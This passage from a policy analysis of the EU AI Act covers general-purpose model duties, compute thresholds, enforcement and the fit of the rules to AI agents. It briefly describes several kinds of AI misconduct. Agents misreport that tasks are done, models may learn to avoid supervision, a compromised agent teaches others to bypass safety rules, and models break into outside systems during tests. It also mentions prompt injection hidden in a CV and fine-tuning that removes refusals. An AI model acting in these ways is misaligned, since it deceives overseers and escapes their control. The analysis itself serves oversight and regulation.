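| Duty | Ordinary model | Free and open-source model | Model with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep technical documentation for the authorities | Yes | No | Yes |
| Give information to companies that build systems on the model | Yes | No | Yes |
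| Have a policy for complying with copyright law | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Publish a summary of the training content | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Appoint a representative in the EU, if based elsewhere | Yes | No | Yes |
| Notify the Commission, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and secure the model | No | No | Yes |

Providers of models with systemic risk have all these duties, even if the model is open-source. The rules have applied since 2 August 2025, but providers of models that were already on the market have until August 2027 to comply.

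### Counting computing operations

The Act defines a systemic risk as one that is specific to the most capable models and could affect the EU on a large scale, for example by harming public health, security or fundamental rights. The European Commission counts losing control over a model as a systemic risk.

Capability is hard to measure, so Article 51 uses a stand-in. A model is presumed to be among the most capable if its training took more than 10^25 operations, where an operation is roughly one addition or multiplication. A common rule of thumb for estimating the total is:

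training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Parameters are the numbers inside the model that training adjusts, and tokens are the pieces of words it trains on. For each parameter and each token, the computer does about two operations to run the text through the model and about four to work out how to adjust it. Suppose a company trains a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens:

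6 × 10^11 × (1.5 × 10^13) = 9 × 10^24

The model is 10% below the threshold. But the count is cumulative, and the European Commission still treats it as the same model after the provider trains it further. If the company uses another 2 × 10^24 operations to train the model to solve mathematical problems, the total reaches 1.1 × 10^25 and the extra duties apply.

The company must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will. Since companies plan their computing in advance, the Commission expects them to estimate it before the main training run begins.

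The company can argue that its model isn't among the most advanced, but it has to provide the evidence, such as scores on standard tests. The duties continue while the Commission decides. The company can't argue that its safeguards have made a highly capable model harmless, because the Commission treats safeguards as a way of meeting the duties.

Advances in AI have made the threshold less selective. In *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), the European Commission put the cost of training a model of this size at tens of millions of euros and counted only a handful of companies that developed models with systemic risk. As computing gets cheaper, more companies can reach the threshold. The Act also defines the highest capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models of the day, which keep improving, so a fixed threshold will include more and more models that are well behind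 the leaders. The Commission must adjust the threshold when necessary, and its *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* describes the threshold as under review. The 2026 amendments did not change it.

### What the Code of Practice adds

Under Article 55, the provider of a model with systemic risk must test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, and must assess and reduce systemic risks. The provider must also report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay and protect the model, and the computers it runs on, against attack.

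The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) gives the details. Independent experts drafted it with input from companies, academics and civil society. Its chapters on transparency and copyright are for all providers, while its chapter on safety and security is only for providers of models with systemic risk.

A company that signs the third chapter writes a framework explaining how it will manage these risks. It must always consider four: cyberattacks, loss of control, harmful manipulation of people, and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. For cyberattacks, the company might define a level of hacking ability at which a model would need stronger safeguards. The company then tests the model, adds safeguards, decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and sends the AI Office a report with its reasons.

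The Code also sets deadlines for reporting serious incidents, counted from when a company learns that its model was involved. The company has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for other serious harm to health, rights or property.

The weakest part is the decision about what risk is acceptable, because the company sets the criteria itself, though it has to justify them. The start-up with the ranking tool has the same difficulty in deciding how much bias to tolerate, but it can look to equality law and court judgments. No court has ever ruled on how much help with a biological weapon is acceptable.

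Euronews counted 26 companies among the first to sign the Code in August 2025. The European Commission now lists 21 signatories of the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused, arguing that the Code restricts innovation. No Chinese developer is on the list.

A company that doesn't sign the Code has the same legal duties, but must convince the Commission in some other way that it meets them. The European Union confirmed in the preamble to the 2026 amendments that signing a code doesn't create a presumption of conformity, as following a harmonised standard would. The same amendments removed the Commission's power to give a code general validity throughout the EU, so the Commission can't bind Meta to the Code that way.

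### How much of this is product law?

These rules keep some of the vocabulary of product law. The duties fall on a "provider", most of them concern models placed on the market, and providers will be able to rely on harmonised standards once these exist. But the rules lack several central parts of the New Legislative Framework.

General-purpose models need no conformity assessment or CE marking. The start-up in Lisbon has to check its ranking tool against a set of requirements and sign a declaration before selling it, while the developer of a far more powerful model signs no such declaration and no notified body examines the model. The developer must instead assess and reduce risks for as long as the model is in use. This makes sense for a product that its developer keeps retraining and whose uses nobody can list in advance, but it also means that nobody has to certify at any point that the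 model is safe enough to sell.

Only the Commission, through its AI Office, can enforce the duties of model providers, while national authorities supervise toys, lifts and most high-risk AI systems. A model reaches all 27 countries at once, and few national authorities could hire enough people who understand it. The disadvantage is that no other authority can step in if the Commission is slow or under political pressure.

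Finally, the Code regulates **the provider as an organisation**. One of the ten commitments in its safety and security chapter requires signatories to assign four responsibilities for systemic risks: overseeing them, owning them, supporting and monitoring their management, and providing assurance that the arrangements work. The people responsible must have enough staff, money, information and computing power, and the company must promote a "healthy risk culture". The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) analyses this commitment and compares it with practice in other safety-critical industries.

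A toy inspector would not normally ask about a factory's risk culture. The rules for general-purpose models differ less from the high-risk rules, which also require the start-up to have a quality management system that lists who is responsible for what. But the purpose of that system is to help the start-up produce a compliant tool. The law has no detailed list of requirements for a general-purpose model itself, so it relies much more on how well the company is run.

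### What the AI Office can do

The AI Office has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. According to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, it can:

- demand information;
- demand access to a model in order to test it;
- require the provider to reduce a risk;
- fine the provider;
- have the model restricted, withdrawn or recalled.

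It prefers to start with "technical compliance dialogues", in which its staff and the company discuss how to improve the company's practices.

Under Article 101, the maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €50 billion could be fined up to €1.5 billion. The Commission must show that the company acted intentionally or negligently, and it must take into account any commitments the company made under the Code. Unlike the high-risk rules, Article 101 sets no lower maximum for small companies, so a laboratory with a turnover of €20 million could in principle be fined the full €15 million, although every fine must be proportionate.

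The 2026 amendments also put the AI Office in charge of many AI systems. Under Article 75, it alone supervises a system if the same company, or group of companies, made both the system and the model it runs on, as with a developer's own chatbot. The main exceptions are AI in regulated products such as lifts, and systems for critical infrastructure, policing, border control, banking and the courts.

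When the AI Office supervises an AI system, it can inspect the company's offices, copy its records, question its staff and impose daily penalties until it cooperates. The powers that the Commission lists for models do not include inspections. This may not matter much in practice, because a company that makes a leading model usually also sells a chatbot based on it, but a developer that only supplies models to others is harder to inspect.

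### Capable models below the threshold

Meyers and colleagues doubt that training compute is a sufficient, or even necessary, sign of risk. Their project received support or input from Amazon and Microsoft, which have an interest in the conclusion, but the technical argument is sound. Developers can use distillation, which trains a small model on a large one's answers, to get much of the large model's ability with far less computing. Small specialised models can also be dangerous in their own field. The threshold counts only training compute, although some models perform much better when they do more computing before they answer.

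The Act already partly addresses this problem by letting the Commission designate a model trained with fewer than 10^25 operations as having systemic risk if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. The Commission can consider factors such as test results and how many businesses use the model. It can act on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. The guidelines may also help with distillation, because the Commission interprets "model" broadly. If a company distils its own model, the smaller version may count as part of the larger model's lifecycle.

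The Commission may have difficulty finding out about a model below the threshold. The provider doesn't have to notify anybody and gives its documentation to the AI Office only on request. An open-source provider may have no such documentation. The extra duties also begin only when the Commission informs the provider that it has designated the model, which may have been on sale for months by then. Designation should work reasonably well for a popular model that outside researchers test within days of its release, but it is much less reliable for an obscure model that is very good at designing viruses.

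The Commission could reduce this problem by adding capability tests to the threshold, which Article 51 allows. If it only raises the threshold, fewer harmless models will have the extra duties, but the Commission will have to find more of the dangerous ones itself.

### The provider's own evidence

The provider estimates its own computing use, tests its own model and writes its own risk report, and it has a large financial stake in the results. The same is true of the start-up that checks its own ranking tool, but the possible harm from a general-purpose model is much greater.

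The Code addresses part of this objection. Signatories must also have qualified independent evaluators test the model, unless it is similar to one they have already shown to be safe or they have searched and found no suitable evaluator. The evaluators still depend on the company for access, and probably for future work. The requirement doesn't bind companies that haven't signed, though the Commission could reasonably ask what they do instead.

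The AI Office can test models itself or have independent experts do so, which gives providers a good reason to report their own results honestly. The strength of that incentive depends on the AI Office's staff. In the 2026 amendments, the European Union required that the AI Office get adequate resources and called for enough permanent employees with technical expertise. But it made this subject to the ordinary budget procedure, so the amendments provide no money.

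### Fine-tuning and open weights

Other companies often adapt a model by training it a little further, which is called fine-tuning. According to the European Commission, they become providers of the new version only if they use more than a third of the computing that went into the original. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* explains that a company that exceeds this threshold takes on all the extra duties if the original has systemic risk. If the original does not have systemic risk, the company only has to document its own changes and the new data.

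For the model in the worked example, a third is about 3.7 × 10^24 operations. Hardly anybody uses that much computing for fine-tuning, and the Commission deliberately set the limit high so that people could build on existing models freely. But the amount of computing is a poor measure of how much a change matters. Training a model to stop refusing dangerous requests takes a tiny fraction of that amount, so whoever does it does not become the provider of a model. The guidelines created this gap, though a lower limit would have covered thousands of harmless projects.

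The original provider may still be responsible. Article 55 requires it to assess risks from the use of its model, arguably including the risk that somebody will remove the safeguards. If the model runs only on the provider's own computers, the provider can watch for this and block any customer who tries it.

It can't do so if it has published the model's weights, the parameters anyone needs to run a copy. Open-source providers below the systemic-risk level are exempt from most duties, on the reasoning that openness already provides transparency. The exemption is fairly narrow. PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign Code of Practice* reports that a provider loses it by charging for commercial use or collecting users' personal data for anything other than security.

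Above that level, providers of open models have all the duties, but some of these duties are poorly suited to open models. Protecting the weights from theft achieves little when anyone can download them. A recall also does little, because the AI Office can have a model removed from a website but not from the computers of people who have copies. The provider's assessment before it publishes the weights therefore matters far more than anything it does later, and neither the Code nor the 2026 amendments can change this.

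### Who answers for a shared fault?

Suppose the start-up in Lisbon builds its ranking tool on another company's language model, which is below the systemic-risk threshold. Something in the model causes the tool to give lower scores to applicants with foreign-sounding names.

The start-up is the provider of the tool and has all the high-risk duties. The developer has the duties for the model, including telling the start-up what the model can do, where its training data came from and how the data were selected. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* reports that the developer no longer has the model duties if it has clearly excluded the EU market. If the start-up still puts the model into a tool for the EU, the Commission treats the start-up as the model's provider too, although it may know very little about how the model was trained.

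The documentation might not reveal the bias, so the start-up may need the developer's help. Once the high-risk rules apply, the two companies must agree in writing on the information, access and assistance the start-up needs to comply. The 2026 amendments made breaches of this duty punishable with fines, which should help a small company negotiate with a large one.

The duty also covers developers of open-source models, though not suppliers of other open-source components. It is unclear how the duty would work when thousands of companies download a model without contacting the developer. Meyers and colleagues want the AI Office to clarify what suppliers must do, so that the duty doesn't discourage them from offering useful components.

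The two companies also have different supervisors. A Portuguese authority would investigate the tool, while the AI Office supervises the model. If the authority can't get the information it needs about the model, it can ask the AI Office, which has to obtain it and pass on whatever is relevant within 30 days. This is a sensible response to the concern that each supervisor will have only part of the information.

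The clearest remaining gap is in sharing information once somebody discovers the fault. The start-up has to report a serious incident to the authorities. But Meyers and colleagues point out that the Act doesn't require the start-up and the developer of an ordinary model to tell each other about serious incidents. The developer also has no duty to report incidents itself. Ten other recruitment companies could be using the same model, with the same bias, and might not hear about it. The paper proposes an incident-sharing system across industries, with standard reports and protection for trade secrets. Such a system would be more useful than moving the threshold, since most companies that build on general-purpose models will never use one with systemic risk.

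## How well do the rules fit AI agents?

An AI agent plans and carries out several steps towards a goal, using tools such as email, a web browser or a company's database. The AI Act does not define agents, but it applies to them. *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, a page on the European Commission's help service for companies, explains that the Act's definitions of an AI system and a general-purpose model are "sufficient to cover AI agents". An AI system can have any degree of autonomy, and its outputs can influence "physical or virtual environments", for example by sending an email or deleting a file.

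Rules designed for products may not suit software that decides for itself how to do a job. Suppose a company in Dublin sells an agent for general office work, built on another company's model. The agent reads email, keeps the calendar and writes documents. The seller does not offer it for any high-risk use. A furniture company in Ghent subscribes, and its office manager tells the agent to fill a vacancy for a bookkeeper. The agent writes an advertisement, collects 80 applications, ranks them, invites the top five to interviews and rejects the rest.

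### Laws that already apply

Since August 2026, the seller has had to make sure that people who deal with the agent know it is a machine. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) argues that this duty extends to people like the applicants, who never chose to use the agent and only receive its emails. The Act's bans on harmful manipulation and on exploiting vulnerable people also apply. The developer of the underlying model has its own duties, and the Commission can consider a model's autonomy and use of tools when deciding whether it poses systemic risk.

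Data protection law applies because the applications contain personal data. Nannini and colleagues report that Spain's data protection authority published 71 pages of guidance on agents in February 2026. The authority holds that the organisation that uses an agent and decides what to use it for remains responsible for the data, however independently the agent acts. The furniture company therefore can't blame the agent for what happens to the CVs. A separate law protects the confidentiality of the emails in the inbox.

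If customers install the agent as software, the seller must also comply with the Cyber Resilience Act, an EU law on the security of digital products. Since September 2026, sellers have had to report vulnerabilities that attackers are exploiting, and the full requirements take effect in December 2027. The law may not cover an agent that runs only as a web service. EU consumer law also applies when a seller offers an agent to consumers.

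Nannini and colleagues compare nine kinds of agent, from customer service to health care, and conclude that the legal duties depend on what an agent does and hardly at all on how it works inside. The full set of high-risk duties applies to an agent that screens CVs, while mainly transparency duties apply under the AI Act if an agent with the same design summarises meeting notes. They therefore advise providers to start with a complete list of the agent's possible actions, the data it uses, the systems it connects to and the people it affects.

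Nannini and colleagues also find a gap in the safety rules. The EU has a general safety law for consumer products not covered by a more specific one, but they think it probably does not apply to software on its own. The Cyber Resilience Act does apply to software, but it deals with security, and a secure agent can still do harm. Jonas, whose agent deleted his family photographs, may be able to claim compensation afterwards. But if their reading is right, no EU law required anyone to check beforehand that an ordinary agent like his was safe.

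### Is the office agent now high-risk?

The office agent is now choosing between job applicants, which is a high-risk use. Whether it was high-risk all along depends on its intended purpose, which the seller defines. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published for comment in May, make it harder for a seller to avoid the high-risk rules by not mentioning recruitment. Under the draft, if a seller presents a system as useful for almost anything and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the system's intended purpose includes those uses, particularly where they are feasible and reasonably foreseeable. A disclaimer in the terms of service is not enough if the marketing promotes the excluded use.

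The answer for the office agent therefore depends on how the seller presents it:

| How the seller presents the agent | When it is high-risk | Who is the provider of the high-risk system |
|---|---|---|
| As a tool for any office task, with no exclusions | From the day it goes on sale | The seller |
| With recruitment excluded in the terms of service, but with an advertisement in which the agent picks a new employee | From the day it goes on sale | The seller |
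| With recruitment clearly excluded in all its materials | Once somebody turns it to recruitment | The furniture company |

In the last case, the furniture company has changed the agent's purpose and becomes its provider under Article 25. From December 2027, it will have to carry out a conformity assessment and meet all the provider's other duties, even if it uses the agent to fill only one vacancy. The seller will not have to help, because it clearly ruled out such a change, so the work would fall on the company that knows least about the software.

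This is defensible if the office manager ignored a clear warning. The furniture company could have bought a recruitment tool, such as the Lisbon start-up's. But the manager only asked the agent to fill a vacancy, and the agent ranked the applicants without being told to. Asking for a new employee is probably close enough to recruitment for Article 25 to apply. If the manager had asked the agent to tidy the inbox, and it had found applications there and ranked them, it would be much harder to say who had changed the purpose. The agent can't become the provider, because only people and organisations can. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25, which could settle such cases.

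The furniture company can't solve the problem by having the manager approve the shortlist. The law firm Arthur Cox notes that under the draft, human involvement doesn't affect whether a system is high-risk, because it doesn't change the system's purpose.

A technical safeguard might work better than a disclaimer. EPD's *Guidelines on High Risk AI systems* (2026) notes that the draft excludes general-purpose systems from the category for influencing elections if they have sufficient safeguards against that use. By analogy, the Dublin company could make its agent refuse to rank applicants. AAIF's *The EU AI Act and the new rules for building AI agents*, which uses a very similar example, advises companies to review an agent's classification whenever they change its purpose, tools, access to data or the people it affects. That is good advice for planned changes, but it doesn't help when the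 agent takes up the new task by itself.

Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, are more sceptical of the Act, but they too think the draft provides much-needed clarity. They still find borderline cases, such as an agent that trains a company's new staff, which might or might not count as a system for vocational training. They cite a 2023 study by the German initiative appliedAI, in which experts could not clearly classify nearly 40% of 106 uses of AI. The study came out before the Act was final, so the share may well be lower now.

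Like the Council's 2022 position on general-purpose systems, the draft guidelines give sellers a strong reason to exclude all high-risk uses. Customers who ignore the exclusion will then become providers, often without realising it. But the guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice can give a final interpretation.

### Is a new tool a substantial modification?

Now suppose the seller accepts that its agent is high-risk and assesses it for use in recruitment before selling it. While ranking the bookkeepers, the agent finds a people-search website that the seller never tested it with, and starts looking up the applicants' names.

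The seller would have to repeat the conformity assessment if using the people-search website counts as a substantial modification, which is an unplanned change that affects the agent's purpose or its compliance with the requirements. Nannini and colleagues conclude that choosing a tool from a list the provider has tested and documented does not count. The website was not on the list, and it brings in data that nobody has checked for errors or bias, so using it probably does count. In the original case, the agent was not sold for any high-risk use and had no earlier assessment, so the important change was its new purpose.

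An agent can also change without any new tool. It may store memories of earlier tasks, and these may gradually alter how it ranks people. The Commission's general guide to product law has a test for software changes, under which a product counts as new if three things are true:

1. The change alters the product's original functions, type or performance in a way the first risk assessment did not anticipate.
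2. The hazard is different or the risk is higher.
3. Somebody makes the changed product available or puts it into service.

The test works for an update that a manufacturer sends out on a particular day. It is a poor fit for an agent that drifts a little every week on the same customer's computer, because there may be no single change to assess and nobody supplies the product again. Nannini and colleagues consider this the deepest structural problem in the current rules.

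Testing everything in advance is unrealistic. An agent that has *k* tools and takes *n* steps can use them in up to *k*^*n* different sequences, which is a million for 10 tools and 6 steps. Nannini and colleagues instead recommend that the provider regularly record the agent's tools, memory and rules, compare its behaviour with what the provider originally tested, and start a review when the difference exceeds a set limit.

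They conclude that if a high-risk agent's behaviour drifts in ways its provider can't trace, the agent can't meet the Act's requirements and should not be on the EU market. When they wrote in April 2026, the high-risk rules were due to start that August, though they already thought December 2027 more realistic. The EU has since adopted the later date, so their conclusion takes effect then. The result is harsh, but product law is supposed to keep products off the market if nobody can show that they are safe. Providers can also avoid it fairly simply by restricting the agent to tools they have tested, though whether customers would accept a less useful agent is a commercial question.

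### Can the office manager stop it?

Under Article 14, the person who oversees a high-risk system must be able to understand its limits, override or reverse its output, and stop it in a safe state, as far as this is appropriate and proportionate. This suits a program that only produces a ranking, which a person can review before acting on it. But the office agent could send 75 rejections before the manager has read the first one, and stopping it then wouldn't recall them.

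Gardhouse and colleagues have a similar objection to automatic shutdown. Somebody has to decide in advance what should trigger it, which is hard when the agent works in unfamiliar situations. Restoring an earlier version of the system doesn't help if the agent has already done something irreversible.

Nannini and colleagues propose that an agent wait for approval before taking an irreversible action that would otherwise leave too much risk. Only the steps that depend on that action need to wait. The office agent could book a meeting room for the interviews while the rejections wait for approval.

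They also explain why an instruction such as "never send a rejection without approval" is not a reliable control. Somebody could trick the agent into ignoring it, or the model may have learned during training that avoiding supervision brings a reward. It is safer to set the email account's permissions so that the agent can read and draft messages but not send them. The furniture company would also need records that do not depend on the agent's own reports. In tests by Natalie Shapira and colleagues, some agents reported that they had completed a task when the system's state showed that they had not.

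Engineers can therefore do much of what Article 14 requires, but the agent saves less time the more often the manager has to approve something. If she approves all 75 rejections with one click, she is close to being the "moral crumple zone" that the EU's ethics advisers warned about in 2018, because she takes the blame for decisions she had no real chance to examine.

Gardhouse and colleagues see another weakness in the duties of deployers. The provider has to design oversight measures, but they think the Act does not clearly require the deployer to implement complex ones. This seems a little too pessimistic, because deployers have to follow the instructions for use, which must describe the oversight measures. If those instructions require approval before every rejection, a furniture company that switches the approval off is probably breaking the Act. The weakness is more serious when the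 instructions are vague.

### Risks nobody listed

Gardhouse and colleagues doubt that the risk management in Article 9 is enough for agents, even though it continues throughout a system's life. They illustrate the problem with a shop. In 2025 the AI company Anthropic had its model Claude run a vending machine in its office, and Claude lost money, partly because employees talked it into discounts. A later version did much better there, but when the same system ran a machine at the Wall Street Journal, it lost more than $1,000, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish. These trials show how hard it is to predict what customers will try, though they are weak evidence of how well an agent would run a shop today, because models have improved a great deal since then.

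But a provider can limit the damage from mistakes it has not predicted. For example, it can set a spending limit without foreseeing the live fish. The Spanish data protection authority recommends that an agent should not do all three of the following without human oversight: process material from untrusted sources, use sensitive data, and take actions that affect people. The office agent does all three when it reads strangers' CVs, handles their personal details and sends out rejections. An applicant could hide an instruction in white text in her CV to rank her first. The rule reduces this risk even if nobody at the seller has thought of the trick.

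Gardhouse and colleagues also criticise Article 15, which requires an appropriate level of accuracy. A decision can be accurate only if there is a correct answer, and there may be none when an agent divides scarce housing assistance between families. This is a fair criticism of the Act, but it isn't really about agents, because the start-up's ranking tool has the same problem. Gardhouse and colleagues think the article's robustness requirement fits agents better, since it concerns whether a system behaves stably as conditions change. However, the Act mostly connects robustness with technical faults and backup systems. An agent could work without any fault and still cause harm by pursuing its goal through unacceptable means.

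### Who is responsible for the agent's tools?

The Act places almost no duties on the operator of an ordinary website or database, even if an agent relies on it. The operator of the people-search website, for example, does not develop a model, provide an AI system or deploy one. If the website were an AI service for scoring applicants, its maker would be the provider of a high-risk system.

Suppose the website confuses one applicant with a woman of the same name who was convicted of fraud, and the agent moves her to the bottom of the list. The seller needs a written agreement with its suppliers, but it can't have one with a website the agent found by itself that morning. Data protection law may give the applicant a claim against the website, but the AI Act does not require the website's operator to help the seller find out what went wrong. Nannini et al. and Gardhouse et al. both identify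 this as a gap.

It may even be unclear how many AI systems there are. The office agent might pass the vacancy to three smaller agents, one that searches, one that ranks and one that writes emails. According to Nannini and colleagues, these could count as one system or four, depending on whether the smaller agents are on the market separately. If they are, and the ranking agent comes from another company, there may be several providers with separate assessments.

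Gardhouse and colleagues call this a "many-hands problem", in which no participant knows enough to manage the whole risk. The seller does not know which tasks the furniture company will give the agent, and the furniture company does not know how the developer trained the model. To address this, the Act requires companies to share information, but those further down the chain have little power to demand details.

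### Agents that affect other agents

Suppose many applicants use agents too, and their agents keep sending revised CVs until the applicants get an interview. The office agent finds that the CVs all look alike, so it relies more on the people-search website. An honest applicant who wrote one CV herself drops down the list because the website has nothing on her. Every agent has done what its user wanted, and testing any one of them alone might have found nothing wrong.

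Something like this has already happened with much simpler software. Gardhouse and colleagues cite a study of German petrol stations in which pricing algorithms raised margins at drivers' expense. Problems can also spread directly between agents. In the tests by Shapira and colleagues, one compromised agent taught others to bypass safety rules.

The Act does address some interactions between systems. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to cope with errors that arise from contact with other systems, and providers must, where relevant, monitor how their systems interact with other AI systems after sale. The Code of Practice for general-purpose models also lists collusion between AI systems as a possible source of systemic risk. But each provider assesses only its own system, and no EU law sets out how to combine the assessments when several systems cause harm together. Gardhouse and colleagues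 suggest that the AI Office or another central body pool the information that companies already report under the Act. This would help officials spot a pattern, but it would not determine which company has to fix the problem.

### What the Commission and the standards bodies are doing

The European Commission has been cautious about agents. In its answer for companies, it calls its views on them "only preliminary" and promises to consider strategies for their risks "if need be". It has also invited bids from outside experts to evaluate the safety and security of agents. MLex's *How will AI agents be regulated under AI Act* reports that a lawmaker asked the Commission whether it planned a dedicated strategy for agents. *Agents and the EU Act*, by the security company Netskope, quotes an answer that a lawmaker received at a hearing: "Yes, they are, they are covered." This settles little, since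 hardly anybody now disputes that the Act covers agents. Guidance on substantial modification would be more useful, and the Commission has to issue it, but the Act sets no deadline.

The European standards bodies are addressing some of the problems. Nannini and colleagues examined the drafts as they stood in January 2026. One draft, on cybersecurity, uses an email agent as an example and recommends that it have read-only access. Another, on risk management, takes a system's autonomy into account. Most of the drafts were confidential, so Nannini and colleagues often inferred what a standard must contain from the article it implements.

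It finds three subjects the drafts do not cover: agents that delegate to other agents, memory that builds up between tasks, and tools that an agent discovers itself. Following the standards would therefore create no presumption of conformity on these points. A provider would have to find its own solution for the people-search website and defend that solution to an authority.

The standards for the Cyber Resilience Act have a similar gap. Twenty-six cover particular kinds of product, such as password managers and routers, but none covers agents. The group drafting the web browser standard decided to leave out browsers with built-in agents because there was not yet enough experience to standardise them. Waiting is sensible because a premature standard could entrench bad practice, but waiting also leaves providers without guidance. A revision of the main international standard on AI terms may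 define an agent, and the US standards institute NIST began a programme on agents in February 2026.

### Where the main analyses disagree

The Future Society, an AI governance non-profit, published an early analysis, *Ahead of the Curve*, in June 2025. It proposed that model developers build the basic safety tools, system providers adapt them to each use, and deployers apply them. It also predicted that the technical standards "will likely fail to fully address risks from agents", as quoted by Nannini and colleagues. *Regulating AI Agents* builds on this report and shares a co-author with it, Amin Oueslati, so the two are not independent.

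Nannini and colleagues write mainly for companies that have to comply with the Act. They set out steps, from classifying the agent to monitoring it after sale, and treat many of the difficulties as engineering problems. Gardhouse and colleagues write for policymakers and think the Act applies to agents but does not suit them. In their view, it was written for risks that come from a single product, can be assessed at a fixed time, and belong to a known company.

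Like Gardhouse and colleagues, Nannini and colleagues think product law assumes that a system's important properties are fixed when it goes on sale, and they want the Commission to use its power to review the Act. The two groups disagree mainly about where to look for a solution. Gardhouse and colleagues doubt that better rules will achieve much unless regulators can watch how agents behave after sale.

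They have some evidence for this. The AI Office had about 125 staff in late 2025, spread over six units, only two of which seem to deal with agents. The experts who led the drafting of the Code of Practice wanted 100 people in the AI safety unit alone. Senior technical staff at the AI Office earn $52,000 to $109,000 a year, compared with $126,000 to $175,000 at the UK's AI Security Institute, though EU officials pay no national income tax on their salaries, which narrows the gap somewhat. A national authority, perhaps with even fewer specialists, would normally supervise the office agent instead of the AI Office, because the seller built the agent on another company's model.

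How well the rules fit depends largely on how far sellers can limit what an agent does. With a fixed list of tools, narrow permissions and a pause before irreversible actions, the office agent is not so different from other software, and the approach of Nannini and colleagues should work. If customers want an agent that finds its own tools and works for weeks without supervision, Gardhouse and colleagues are more likely to be right, because an authority would learn little from a check before sale about what the agent does later.

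### Missing, unclear and impractical rules

The problems need different remedies, and only some of them require a new law:

| Problem | Examples | Who could solve it |
|---|---|---|
| There is no rule | General safety checks for agents that are not high-risk; cooperation from the operators of ordinary tools; responsibility for harm that several agents cause together | The Parliament and the Council, on a proposal from the Commission |
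| There is a rule, but its meaning is unclear | Who changed the purpose when the agent took up a new task itself; when gradual drift becomes a substantial modification; whether a group of agents is one system | The Commission through guidelines, and finally the Court of Justice |
| There is a clear rule, but nobody can fully carry it out yet | Showing that a flexible agent still behaves as it did in tests; reconstructing why it took each step; supervising it after sale | Engineers, standards bodies, and the governments that pay for the authorities |

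The Commission could clarify most of the unclear rules before December 2027, since it is already working on the guidelines for Article 25. The practical problems may take longer, and another postponement of the high-risk rules would reduce the pressure on companies to solve them. Guidance cannot supply the missing rules, however, because it cannot give the people-search website a duty that the Act does not contain.

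## Does the law apply before a model reaches the market?

Most duties under the AI Act depend on a company putting its system or model on the EU market. Toy safety law can similarly wait until a manufacturer offers a teddy bear for sale, because a loose eye can't choke a toddler while the bear is still in the factory. The European Commission explains that a company puts a model on the market when it first supplies it for distribution or use in the course of a commercial activity, even if nobody pays for it.

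A model can do harm before it reaches the market. Between July and September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all disclosed that their models had entered outside organisations' systems during tests. Companies also use their own models before releasing them to customers. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) notes that OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before its release. METR, which tests AI models, estimated that the best models inside the companies were on average about two months ahead of the best public ones in early 2026.

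### The exclusions for research and testing

Under Article 2(8), the Act does not apply to research, testing or development before a company puts a system or model on the market or into service. The definition of a general-purpose model has a similar exclusion. These exclusions mean that a university or start-up does not have to write a risk report for every experiment.

Article 2(8) does not exempt testing in real-world conditions, which the Act defines as a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose, meant to collect reliable data. An agent that breaks out onto the internet by accident hardly fits that definition.

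Article 2(6) separately excludes systems and models that a company develops and uses solely for scientific research. This exclusion continues to apply once the model is in use, so its limits matter more. Pistillo reads it narrowly because the preamble distinguishes scientific research from research aimed at a product. Pistillo suggests borrowing a test from EU chemicals law, under which scientific research takes place in controlled conditions with less than a tonne of a substance a year, while product research can run at factory scale. By analogy, the exclusion would cover a model that researchers deliberately train to misbehave so they can study it, but not a system that helps a company train its next commercial model more cheaply.

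Pistillo acknowledges that the analogy has problems. Some purely scientific projects are enormous, such as the particle collider at CERN, and a basic discovery about how models learn may be used in a product the following year. The test is a sensible starting point, but the Court of Justice may well choose a different one.

### A company's own use of its model

Suppose a company gives an unreleased model to its engineers in Paris, who use it every day to write code. The Act applies to *systems* that a provider puts into service for its own use in the EU. But Article 2(1) mentions *models* only when a provider puts them on the market, so on a quick reading, the model is exempt.

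Recital 97, part of the preamble, makes that reading doubtful. If a provider builds a model into its own system and puts the system into service, the model counts as being on the market. The recital makes an exception for models used purely for internal processes that do not affect people's rights and are not essential to a product or service for others. But models with systemic risk "should always be subject to the relevant obligations", in the text reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. The European Commission also treats these models as outside the exception.

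The engineers' model is therefore probably covered if it has systemic risk. The answer would be less clear if all the engineers were in California, because the model would have no obvious use in the EU. Pistillo notes that a recital can help a court interpret an article but can't override one, and still considers the whole question open.

California avoided this uncertainty with Senate Bill 53, which expressly requires large developers to assess and manage catastrophic risks from internal use of their own frontier models.

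### Duties that begin with training

For a model that does reach the market, the provider must assess and reduce systemic risks from the start of the "large pre-training run", the main stage of training, until the model's retirement, the Commission told Soares (2026) in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*. The Commission's guidelines define the lifecycle the same way.

The Code of Practice for general-purpose models follows this approach. Signatories promise to continue developing a model only if they find its systemic risks acceptable, so the promise applies well before the model is ready to sell. Their report to the AI Office must also describe how they have used the model to develop, oversee or evaluate other models. After a serious incident, they must reassess the risks and add safeguards if those risks are no longer acceptable. These commitments are in addition to the Code's reporting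 deadlines.

Taken together, the provisions give roughly these results:

| What the company does | Does the Act apply? |
|---|---|
| Builds a small model only to study how models fail | Probably not, because of Article 2(6) |
| Trains and tests a model, then abandons it | Probably not, because of Article 2(8) |
| Gives staff in the EU a model with systemic risk for everyday work | Probably, because of recital 97 |
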